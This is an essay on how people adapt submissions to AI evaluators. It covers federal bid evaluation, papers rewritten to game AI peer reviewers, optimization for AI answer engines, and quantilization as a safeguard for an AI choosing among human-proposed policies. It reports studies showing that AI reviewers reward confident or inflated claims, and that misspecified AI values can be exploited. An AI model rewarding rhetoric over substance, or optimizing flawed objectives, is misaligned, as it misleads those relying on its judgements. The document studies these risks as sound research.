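Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said that agencies used to get perhaps 10 responses to a request and now get 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us". The remark, reported in FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, is one official's rough impression. It covers requests for proposals as well as requests for information, which agencies use for market research before any contest begins. Several companies now sell tools that draft the responses.

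Writing a detailed, well-organised proposal used to take a firm weeks, so such a proposal was some evidence that the firm was serious and understood the work. Anyone can now use a chatbot to make a proposal look polished. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement acknowledged this when it asked vendors how it could tell "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from generated text.

The highway contracts suggest a partial solution. A spreadsheet could rank 500 A+B bids in a second, and it wouldn't matter whether a chatbot had helped write them, because the winning firm would still have to pay for any days it ran late. Where an agency can't specify the result that exactly, it could ask the leading firms to perform a sample task. Either method costs an unqualified firm more than producing a well-written paragraph does.

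Agencies are also considering using AI to read proposals. In a 2026 request for proposals, the Defense Department told bidders that it might use AI to summarise their proposals, check that they met the requirements and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. It added that officials would make all final judgements. AI could still have a lot of influence, since a tired evaluator with hundreds of proposals may read little beyond the summary, and presentation can sway AI judges.

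### The TRAX case

A dispute over a $449 million Army contract has tested what happens when evaluators see an AI's opinion of the bids. The Army chose Southwest Range Services to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and a competing bidder, TRAX International, complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews such awards. Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) reported in May that the GAO had rejected the complaint.

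TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the federal government. According to Federal News Network, the GAO had agreed that the Army wrongly recorded a weakness in TRAX's proposal, but judged the error harmless. TRAX argued that the weakness looked like "a classic AI hallucination" and included invented references to its proposal that no evaluator had checked.

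An Army analyst had used an AI platform called FAST TRACK to evaluate three of the proposals, as a test for future contests. According to a 2026 article in the National Law Review, the government first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the three reports and had found it unusable. Later declarations revealed that the other two, on TRAX and Southwest, had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

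The court ruled that all three reports belonged in the official record of the decision because the officials had considered them while judging the bids, whether or not they had relied on them or liked them. The court could then compare the reports with the Army's own evaluation. It found that several passages in the evaluation of the third bidder matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence.

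TRAX still lost. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest overlapped only minimally, and TRAX couldn't show that the AI had caused any error in the findings it challenged. The court held that "more is needed" to show improper reliance, according to a second National Law Review article. The same article reports that the court issued a separate order on October 5, 2026, seeking more information about the government's declarations.

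The ruling makes it easier to discover that officials consulted an AI, but a losing bidder still has the difficult job of proving that the AI changed something. Matching sentences suggest that text from the AI reached the final evaluation, but they don't show whether an official checked the proposal and agreed or just copied the text. Federal News Network notes that no federal acquisition rule specifically covers the use of AI to evaluate bids, although general rules still require officials to exercise independent judgement.

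### Whether bidders adapt to an AI evaluator

TRAX was about a selector's possible error, not about bidders adapting to a selector. The Army was only testing its tool, so bidders had no announced AI criterion to write for. That could change as more agencies disclose their use of AI and more AI reports enter court records. A bidder whose lawyers see what an AI praised and criticised will know more about how to write the next proposal. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer, told Federal News Network that disclosure probably wouldn't affect proposals much, but that it might.

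Albania announced a far larger role for AI in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would decide public tenders. A year later the government was still specifying what Diella would do in procurement, so there is no record of bids to examine.

None of these cases measures how bidders adapt to an AI evaluator. The 500 responses show that companies use AI to write, which they might do just as much for human readers. To measure adaptation, an agency could announce in a random half of a set of similar tenders that an AI will score the proposals. The same AI would score every proposal in both halves, and experts would judge each one without knowing which half it came from. If the announcement raised the AI's scores but not the experts', bidders would probably be tailoring their proposals to the AI. The agency would also need to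 follow the winning firms until the work was done, because a proposal that scores well with both the AI and the experts may still come from a firm that can't do the job.

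## Research papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Researchers have run something close to that experiment on academic papers. Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, other researchers review and usually score it. Submissions to the large AI conferences have grown faster than the number of reviewers, and AI models now do some of the reviewing, with or without permission. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), detection software classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). Another large conference, AAAI, officially supplied AI reviews alongside the human ones that year.

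Authors therefore have good reason to wonder what an AI reviewer rewards. The author is the proposer, and the AI reviewer is the selector, or at least advises the people who select. AI models did the rewriting in the experiments, so the results show how much authors could gain by adapting, but not how many do.

### Holding the content fixed

Researchers test whether an AI reviewer rewards wording by changing only how a paper is written and having the same model score both versions. If the methods, data and results are the same, any consistent difference in score must come from the presentation. Comparing different papers wouldn't show this, because researchers who do better work often write better too.

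Four studies used versions of this fixed-content test. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, included it in a larger simulation of academic publishing. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI model each paper and one AI review of it, then asked for a single rewrite. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had an AI model revise each paper for up to eight rounds, using the reviewer's comments and keeping the best version so far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, which was about 3.5% of the text.

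| Study | Papers | AI reviewers | Result on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Gu and colleagues | Human-written ICLR papers | DeepSeek-R1 | Average rose from 5.69 to 5.94 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 ICLR 2026 papers | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average rose by 0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues | More than 500 unpublished papers | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Average rose by 1.21, and 75.1% of papers gained at least 1 point |
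| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | About 38% of papers gained significantly |

On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so a gain of 1.21 points can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites cost about 25 cents per paper.

More effort brought larger gains. When Yang and colleagues rewrote some of their own papers just once, Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose by 0.33 points, compared with 1.53 for the full procedure. Luck can't explain much of the larger gain, although keeping the best of eight attempts does favor lucky scores. Sonnet 4's scores for an unchanged paper typically varied by 0.28 points, and each round averaged three reviews. By a rough calculation, picking the highest of eight such averages would add less than a quarter of a point by luck.

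Li, Zhang and colleagues reworded each paper's abstract in three ways: one kept the exact meaning, one rewrote the abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. The 38% success rate counts every paper for which at least one of the three raised the average of eight reviews by a statistically significant amount. With three tries at the usual 5% threshold, up to 14% of papers could succeed by chance, so 38% is well above chance but probably overstates the share with a real effect. The reported average gains, 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, include only the successes.

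They also tested 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, using only the second kind of rewording. Four papers gained significantly with Gemini and one with GPT, compared with the one expected by chance alone.

### Real revision and mere polish

Li, Gu and colleagues found both improvement and gaming in one simulation. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and had an AI model write 100 more on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 then filled every role in the review process, including three reviewers and a chair, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. The AI model revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them.

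The first revision raised the scores of 22 AI-written papers by 0.30 points on average, and those of 35 human-written papers by 0.36. To see whether the papers had really improved, two of the study's authors compared passages from the AI-written papers before and after revision. They judged that 81 of 174 fixable issues (47%) had improved, though the counts in the study's appendix add up to 194 fixable issues, which would lower the share to 42%. Either way, the reviews led to a good deal of real improvement in the text.

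But the same study found that polishing the wording of human-written papers, without responding to any criticism, raised their average score by 0.25 points when the AI polished 40% of the text. Their initial scores were about the same as those of the 35 papers that gained 0.36 points from revision. An AI model also wrote those revisions, so more than half of that gain could have come from its style. Luck may also explain some of the gain, because the simulation revised only low-scoring papers, and a paper that was unlucky in its first review will usually score higher in its second, even if unchanged.

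The AI reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers in the first round and only 49% of the human-written ones, even though the AI writer had predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments. A reviewer who sees only the text can't easily detect this, and neither could the people who later compared the papers.

For that comparison, the researchers chose the 15 pairs of papers on the same topic where the AI reviewer had scored the AI-written paper furthest above the human one. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 judgements (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in four. Even so, their judgements were very different from those of the AI reviewer, which favoured the AI paper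 in all 15 pairs.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper, and three had co-written the study. The researchers also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers so that they wouldn't stand out, which may have made those papers look worse. Choosing the widest gaps also selects the cases where the AI reviewer was most likely to have made a mistake, so the result is weak evidence about typical papers.

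### Easier to praise than to forgive

Yang and colleagues looked at changes in the reviews as well as the scores. They had another AI model compare the reviews from before and after each round of revision. The praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds, but the criticism became harsher in 31.6%. In 15.8% of the rounds where the overall score rose, the criticism also became harsher.

In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only two datasets. The revision described the same two as "complementary data regimes". In the next review, the reviewer repeated this phrase as a strength and complained less about the small number of datasets, and the paper's score rose from 3 to 6. The reviewer had treated a new description of the same evidence as additional evidence.

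A paper's substance still affects the score an AI reviewer gives it. When a paper had a concrete gap, such as an experiment on only one dataset, its score usually levelled off between 5.0 and 5.5, however much AI rewrote it. A paper's contents seem to affect the reviewer's criticism more than its praise, which follows what the paper claims about itself.

The comparison of praise and criticism relies on an AI judge, which may also respond to wording. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) applied the fixed-content test to 29 automated measures of review quality, and 23 of them gave significantly different scores to reviews that made the same points in different words. Yang and colleagues tested their judge on pairs of human reviews with very different ratings, and it usually identified which was more favourable. But this test doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish stronger praise from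 warmer language.

### Was the content really fixed?

The test requires that rewriting not change the science, which is hard to guarantee. Yang and colleagues locked the data, tables, figures, equations and numerical results, and let the AI rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion. Three people then compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten versions without knowing which was which. By the study's threshold, only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for staying the same, but the main claims scored 0.97.

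A paper's claims are part of its content, so if they get stronger while the evidence stays the same, the paper becomes less sound and a good reviewer should lower its score. The interior ministry's inflated forecast was the same kind of change. Some revisions instead cut back claims that had been too strong, which is a real improvement and deserves a higher score.

Baumann and colleagues set looser limits and found that their AI sometimes added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. So the average gain in both studies reflects changes in what the paper claims as well as changes in style. Li, Zhang and colleagues' first kind of rewording comes closest to testing style alone, because it had to keep the abstract's exact meaning. It also raised scores, although it succeeded less often than rewriting from a summary.

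### Newer reviewers

The four studies mostly tested models from 2025 and early 2026, and in several cases used small, cheap versions. Later work suggests that newer models are less easily swayed, though they still can be.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by rewriting each paper in opposite directions, for example emphasising its novelty in one version and playing it down in another. If both versions score higher than the original, the reviewer may simply give higher scores to AI-rewritten text. If one rises and the other falls, the reviewer is responding to the emphasis. The study used 120 ICLR 2026 papers, 4,080 rewrites by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

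Changing one feature in the supposedly favourable direction raised scores by 0.16 points on average, and changing it in the other direction lowered them by 0.14. How a paper presented its evidence and its novelty mattered most, while more sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. Changing all six features at once raised scores substantially when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Some reviewers gave lower scores to versions that were meant to score higher. The study concludes that rhetoric is not "a universal reward hack".

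Telling the AI reviewer to be strict lowered its scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to rewording.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues reported a more consistent effect in *Style over Substance?* (October 2026). They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers to sound more or less confident, then gave the rewritten papers to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three models with downloadable weights to review. These models' training data ended before 2026, so it couldn't have included ICLR's acceptance decisions. The reviewers consistently favoured the more confident versions. Rewriting papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

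The cautious versions departed much further from the originals in their hedging than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" or "appears") per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6. The result may therefore show a penalty for heavy hedging more than a reward for confidence.

Such a penalty can be reasonable. Honest authors hedge when their evidence is weak, so a reviewer who doesn't know how a paper was written should read many hedges as a sign of doubt. In the experiment, however, the hedges were unrelated to the evidence. The same will be largely true of real submissions if authors learn to remove hedges to raise their scores. Reviewers could then no longer use hedges to judge the evidence, and careful authors who kept them would be penalized.

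An average can hide effects like these. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers penalised persuasive edits to abstracts on average, but that papers with low initial scores were more susceptible to them. Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that rewording succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI had first scored below 4, and for fewer than 30% of those with middling scores. Some of this is probably chance, since a paper with an unusually low first score would tend to score higher when reviewed again. If the rest is real, rewording helps most for papers the reviewer would otherwise have rejected outright.

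GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are among the newest reviewers in these studies, but stronger models were available by December 2026. A conference that wants to use one of those stronger models would need to repeat the test on it.

### When a higher score is deserved

Some changes in wording should raise a paper's score, so passing the fixed-content test can't be the whole aim. If a rewrite lets a reviewer follow a proof they couldn't follow before, it has given them information about the paper, just as the health ministry's costings gave the AI model information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between clarifying and manipulating. A new account of earlier research may describe a paper's contribution fairly or exaggerate its novelty, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

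Baumann and colleagues reply to the objection that rewriting simply improves papers. They agree that AI can make papers more readable, but point out that nobody checked the rewrites in their experiment and that the AI was writing to please a reviewer without any new evidence. This is a good reason for authors to check what an AI writes for them, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.45 points was deserved.

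AI reviewers in the abstract study also rated soundness, contribution and presentation separately, and rewording raised soundness and contribution more than presentation. If the reviewers had only found the papers easier to read, presentation should have risen most. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI-written reviews at ICLR named clarity as a strength about a third less often than human reviews did. AI reviewers may respond to clear or confident writing by giving the science higher scores. But a clearer abstract could also help a reviewer recognise that a method is sound, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

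A better test is whether the new scores are closer to true quality than the old ones. Suppose experts with access to the code and data spend a week on each of four papers, and an AI reviewer scores the original and two rewrites of each.

| Paper | Experts' rating | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
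| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both rewrites raise the average score by 1 point, so the fixed-content test gives the same result for each. The first reduces the reviewer's error by 50%, while the second increases it by 50% and ranks the two worst papers highest.

The fixed-content test checks only that a reviewer's score stays the same when a paper's style changes, so a reviewer that gave every paper a 7 would pass it. Two older models came close to doing this in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to a group of clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. When the models read only the text, their averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2. An AI reviewer therefore also has to pass a second test, which checks that its score changes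 when the science does.

### What human reviewers would do

The four studies don't report human scores for both versions of the same papers, so they can't show how much of the AI reviewers' response human reviewers would share. Human reviewers would probably share some of it. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer AI-improved scientific texts, especially for clarity and excitement, although they preferred the human original in many cases. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language proficiency and writing style also affect human peer review.

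A conference could test whether a rewrite improved a paper by randomly giving some reviewers the original and others the rewrite, without telling them which they had. It could then compare their scores and ask them factual questions about the paper, such as what the experiment compared and where the method fails. If readers of the rewrite gave higher scores and more correct answers, the rewrite had probably informed them. If they gave higher scores but made more mistakes about the paper's limits, it had probably misled them.

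Such a trial would have to be large, because human reviewers often disagree. If scores for the same paper typically vary by 1.5 points, the conference would need about 175 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.45-point difference. It should also ask reviewers whether they suspected that an AI had written the text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and Lee (2026) found that readers with machine learning expertise couldn't reliably identify AI-written abstracts, but that their beliefs about who had written an abstract still affected their ratings.

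Good writing can sway even careful readers, so the strongest evidence would come from outside the text. Rewriting a paper can't change whether its experiment will give the same result when someone repeats it. Researchers could take papers whose replication results they already know, have an AI reviewer score the originals and the rewrites, and compare how well each set of scores predicts replication. If rewriting mostly raised the scores of papers that replicated, it gave the reviewer useful information, whereas an equal rise for all papers would mean it only inflated the scores.

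Researchers could test an AI reviewer against existing replication results without waiting years, but they would need to make sure that the AI hadn't learned those results in training. Replication also measures only reliability, so a reviewer should still be able to call an experiment dull even if it replicates perfectly.

Some conferences have begun to run controlled trials of AI in reviewing. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns reviewers to work with no AI, open-ended AI help or structured AI help, and senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from. This tests whether AI helps people write better reviews. To learn how authors' adaptation to AI reviewers affects the outcome, a conference would also have to vary the papers.

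### Papers that grow more alike

Rewriting also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so a computer can compare meaning and style. Rewriting raised the average similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. The underlying research hadn't changed, so the papers had mostly converged in how they described it.

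AI help can make writing less useful to a selector even if every author benefits from the clearer prose. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that among papers written without AI help, those in more complex language were more likely to be published after peer review. Among papers written with AI help, the relationship reversed. A reader can learn less about an author from complex prose when an AI model can produce it for anyone.

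If every paper gained the same 0.45 points, the ranking would not change. But an author who didn't rewrite their paper would fall behind, so each has a reason to do it. In practice the gains are uneven, and the ranking changes.

AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes. In Baumann and colleagues' data, AI scores for the same paper correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. One reviewer's preference for a certain style matters less when three others don't share it, but an author who adapts to one AI model may do better with all of them. In a smaller sample, Yang and colleagues found that papers revised for one model gained 1.42 points with that model and 0.88 on average with the others.

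Convergence would be more serious if it spread from wording to the choice of topic. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, every AI-written paper was accepted after at most two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers were still rejected after five. Low-scoring papers were more likely to discuss subjects such as bias, risk and the limitations of existing methods, and human-written papers scored lower the more negative words their abstracts contained. This is only a correlation, and AI-written papers on similar subjects didn't score lower, perhaps because they described those subjects more positively. But an author who noticed the pattern could do as the local government ministry did with its school crossings, and abandon a worthwhile project for one that scores better. A fixed-content test would not detect that loss, because it compares only versions of papers that somebody has written.

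### Websites written for AI answer systems

Website owners face a similar incentive. AI answer systems such as Perplexity search the web, write an answer and cite some of the pages they used. Changing a page so that these systems cite it more is called generative engine optimization. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of this practice.

Aggarwal and colleagues, whose 2024 study named the field, gave an older model, GPT-3.5, five web pages for each question in a large set. They changed one page at a time and measured that page's share of the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. The last column shows when each change would also help the reader.

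| Change to the page | Share of the answer | Does it add information? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Repeating keywords | 17.7% | No |
| Citing sources | 24.6% | Yes, if the sources support the text |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% | No, but it may make the page clearer |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% | Yes, if they are true and relevant |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% | Yes, if they are genuine and relevant |

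Keyword repetition, an old trick for ordinary search engines, didn't work in the experiment. Encouragingly, the changes that worked best could also inform a reader. But the experiment had no strong check that the added statistics and references were true. An invented figure could have raised a page's visibility as much as a real one, so the same edit may or may not add information. Martinez proposes telling improvement from gaming by asking whether a change is truthful, keeps the page's meaning, is open about what it does and contains no hidden instructions.

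The five shares add up to 100%, so any share one page gains comes from the others. When pages cited more sources, the fifth-ranked page more than doubled its share, while the first-ranked page lost 30%. Martinez also reports that individual gains can shrink when competitors optimize too.

The gains in this experiment also depended on the system having already found the page. Some changes that make a page more likely to be cited make it less likely to appear in the search. None of the techniques in the 45 studies had a stable, lasting effect across systems on whether a system found a page or on what readers did next. Research papers don't have to be found first, because the reviewer is given them.

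## A proposed safeguard: an AI that may choose only among policies people write

The AI reviewers could only judge papers that somebody else had written. The same restriction might work as a safeguard for an AI with far more power. Suppose a government lets an AI decide public policy, but nobody is sure that its values are right. It might give slightly too little weight to people's privacy or free time. The government therefore forbids the AI to design policies and lets it choose only among proposals that people submit, as in the road-safety scheme.

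The hope is that most of these proposals will be fairly ordinary. If so, an AI with slightly wrong values can do only limited harm by choosing among them. It might do much more harm if it searched every possible policy for the one it rated highest.

### Why searching for the best policy is risky

RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a search of this kind. A language model played several stakeholders, who criticised a set of policy provisions and suggested changes. The model kept the ideas that raised overall satisfaction, wrote a new version and evaluated it the same way. This may well produce better policies, but each round also favours policies that the evaluation mistakenly rates too highly.

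A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the danger. It is about a language model's possible answers, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 policy proposals.

| Type of proposal | Number | True quality | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The AI ranks the 98 good and mediocre proposals correctly, so its scores for those look reliable. But it overrates some feature of the two bad proposals and ranks them highest. If the AI picks the proposal with the highest score, the government gets a policy worth 0.4, while a random choice would give it 0.74 on average.

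An AI with imperfect values isn't always this dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the AI's valuation of every available policy is within ε of the right one, its favourite is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because at worst it overrates its favourite by ε and underrates the best one by ε. On a 100-point scale, an AI that is never more than 5 points wrong loses at most 10 points. But the limit on error has to hold for every available policy, and errors that are small on the policies people have tested may be much larger on the ones a search finds.

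*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion. In its formal model, a capable enough AI that maximizes its objective causes a catastrophe unless people specify that objective in astronomical detail. An imperfect objective can still be useful in the model if something limits how hard the AI optimizes it.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives a probability for each option, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. It ranks the options by its own estimate of their value and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the idea, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

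With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times what it would be if the AI drew from the whole base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01 it is at most 100 times as much. This is because drawing from the top tenth makes any option at most 10 times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each option's harm multiplied by its probability, so it also can't be more than 10 times as large. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

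No other method can guarantee the same limit and score higher by the AI's own estimate. If a method made some option 11 times as likely as before, and all the harm came from that option, the harm would exceed the limit. A method that keeps the limit can at most raise the highest-scoring options to 10 times their old probability and drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

In the example with 100 proposals, the top-scoring half contains 2 bad proposals and 48 good ones. A random choice from that half has an average quality of 0.88, which is better than taking the top-scoring proposal or choosing at random from all 100. Restricting the AI to human proposals isn't enough, because an AI that always took the top-scoring one would still pick a bad policy.

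*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar method for an AI whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The AI chooses at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the threshold with the best guarantee is 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupted states. The AI has to be less selective when more of the high rewards may be false, so the threshold falls from 0.97 when 1 state in 1,000 is corrupted to 0.78 when 1 in 20 is.

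Taylor's bound also covers only a single choice, which limits its use for public policy. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A 1% risk every year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. Two policies may also be harmless separately but dangerous together. Two separate draws from the top tenth of the menu can make such a pair up to 100 times as likely as two draws from the whole menu.

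The bound is also of little use when ordinary proposals already do a lot of harm. If the average proposal does $110 billion of good and $100 billion of harm, the bound allows an expected harm of $1 trillion.

In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey explains that the method relies on the assumption that people may forget to tell the AI about some kinds of failure but rarely make those mistakes themselves. For a menu of policies, this means people must rarely propose the harmful ones.

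### When proposers learn the criteria

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 policy in 1,000 is harmful but scores highly. An AI that chooses from the top tenth then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking a harmful policy. If proposers learn what the AI rewards and such policies become 1 in 20, that maximum chance rises to 1 in 2.

| How the AI chooses | Highest possible risk if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Highest possible risk if 1 in 20 is harmful |
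|---|---|---|
| At random from all proposals | 0.1% | 5% |
| At random from the top tenth | 1% | 50% |
| At random from the top hundredth | 10% | 100% |

Taylor's theorem still holds, since 50% is 10 times 5%, but the base distribution has changed. No choice of *q* can bring the risk back down to 1%, because even choosing at random from all the proposals now carries a 5% risk.

The same thing happens in the example with 100 proposals. If 40 are now bad, 30 good and 30 mediocre, the top half contains 40 bad proposals and 10 good ones, with an average quality of 0.5. Choosing at random would give an average of 0.61, so the AI's judgement now makes the selection worse.

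*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds this pattern in a small numerical model. Optimizing for one flawed score first raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but further optimization lowered it to 0.40. With another flawed score, true reward fell from the start, even when the optimizer only selected among outputs it was given, because a bad output with a high score was already easy to find.

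The proposers are now doing the search that the government barred the AI from doing. A ministry could use RAND's procedure, with a copy of the government's AI in place of the simulated stakeholders, and submit whatever scored highest after a thousand drafts. A person would have signed the proposal, but unlike an ordinary human idea, it would have been selected for its score from the AI.

Harmful policies could also spread without anyone running a deliberate search, because ministries may copy the features of last year's winners. If copying doubled the share of harmful policies every year, the share would grow from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 20 within six years.

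A single proposer could raise the share of harmful proposals faster by submitting variants. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and its author adds 50 near-copies, 51 out of 1,050 are harmful, or about 1 in 20. The government could prevent this by first choosing one proposer by lot and then considering only that proposer's submissions, though it would have to stop people from setting up dozens of organisations.

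The safeguard could also keep the old base distribution by letting the AI choose only among policies written before anyone knew its criteria. That would restore the 1% limit, but the policies would soon be out of date.

Choosing at random from the top tenth weakens one incentive to game the metric. As with a pass mark, a ministry that is sure of a place gains nothing by exaggerating further. But one commenter on Carey's post notes that "counterfeit performance" isn't guaranteed to stay limited, since everyone being selected might exploit the metric as far as they can. The danger is greater when the cut-off is relative, because each ministry's exaggeration raises the score that the others need.

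### Wrong measurements and wrong values

Proposers can raise a harmful policy's score in two quite different ways, and they call for different remedies.

One way to game the AI is to exploit errors in its measurements, as the interior ministry did with its inflated forecast. Even an AI with perfect values would choose badly in this case, though with accurate information it would reject the policy by its own standard. Audits, binding promises and strategy-robust rules all help with this problem.

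The other way is to serve the AI's values faithfully when they differ slightly from the public's. Suppose the AI gives drivers' lost time only 90% of the weight the public would. Lowering the speed limit on some roads prevents $95 million worth of injuries and costs drivers $100 million worth of time. The public loses $5 million overall, but the AI counts the lost time as $90 million and calculates a gain of $5 million.

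A transport ministry that knows this can propose the same change on 100 such roads. The AI calculates a gain of $500 million, but the public loses $500 million. A 10% error in one weight becomes a large error in judging the policy, because proposers can make the policy as big as they like.

The ministry's forecasts are honest and injuries really do fall, so an auditor would confirm every figure. Yet the new proposal is an improvement only by the AI's standard, and by the public's it is a harm. The local government ministry's switch from school crossings to a deadly junction was similar, but in that case the government may have meant to reward only deaths avoided, whereas here nobody intended the AI to undervalue people's time.

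Better measurement can make this worse. An AI with noisy estimates of injuries would sometimes overlook the speed-limit package, but with accurate estimates it would choose the package every time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that more reliable optimization can reinforce a defect in the criterion.

The two kinds of error also look different afterwards. If the proposer exploited a measurement, the results should fall short of the forecast. If the AI's values are wrong, the results can match the forecast even though people are worse off. To detect this, the government has to ask people what they think of the results, without using the AI to weigh their answers.

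It may be hard to tell in advance whose interests an AI undervalues. *DOCKET* (2026) compared points that language models made about proposed US federal rules with points that human commenters had made about the same matters. The models agreed with labor groups in 44% of the matched pairs and with other groups in 54%. Differences in how the groups framed their arguments explained about half the gap. The rest might reflect the models' values, or human commenters might disagree with labor groups just as often.

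### The case for telling proposers

Adaptation can also make the menu much better. Suppose the AI's estimate of a policy's value is never off by more than 5 points, and the best policy submitted is worth 50. The AI will choose one worth at least 40. If proposers then learn its selection criteria and the best submission is worth 80, the AI will choose one worth at least 70. More generally, if the AI's errors are at most ε on both the old and new proposals, its choice is sure to improve whenever the best proposal improves by more than 2ε.

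Independent checks can help keep the share of harmful proposals small. If 1 proposal in 20 is harmful and a panel of experts rejects 98% of the harmful ones without rejecting many others, about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining proposals is harmful. The limit on the harmful share of the top tenth is then back to about 1%. A panel that caught only 90% would leave it at about 5%. These figures assume that the panel doesn't share the AI's blind spots and that proposers can't also learn to please the panel. Neither assumption would be safe if the panel mostly read an AI's summary of each proposal.

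Informed proposers can also tell the AI things it would otherwise overlook. *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes letting language models judge arguments between policy experts. It argues that the models usually repeat conventional wisdom about policy despite having learned many details that conflict with it, and that they miss the conflicts until someone points them out. A ministry with an unconventional but good policy might not think it worth proposing unless it knew that the AI could recognize such conflicts once they were pointed out.

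Secrecy also doesn't stop people from adapting, because they will guess what the AI rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who believed an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. They did so because they thought an AI would value analytical traits. When the researchers asked people to consider why this belief might be wrong, the effect disappeared.

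Such guesses can change who gets chosen. In one study, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that hired anyone whose analytical score was above 6 out of 7. About 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. In exploratory results, people also played down their creativity and their ethical and social concerns when they expected an AI to assess them. If ministries did the same, a government that kept its AI's criteria secret might receive fewer policies that were imaginative or dealt with fairness, even if the AI would have rated them highly.

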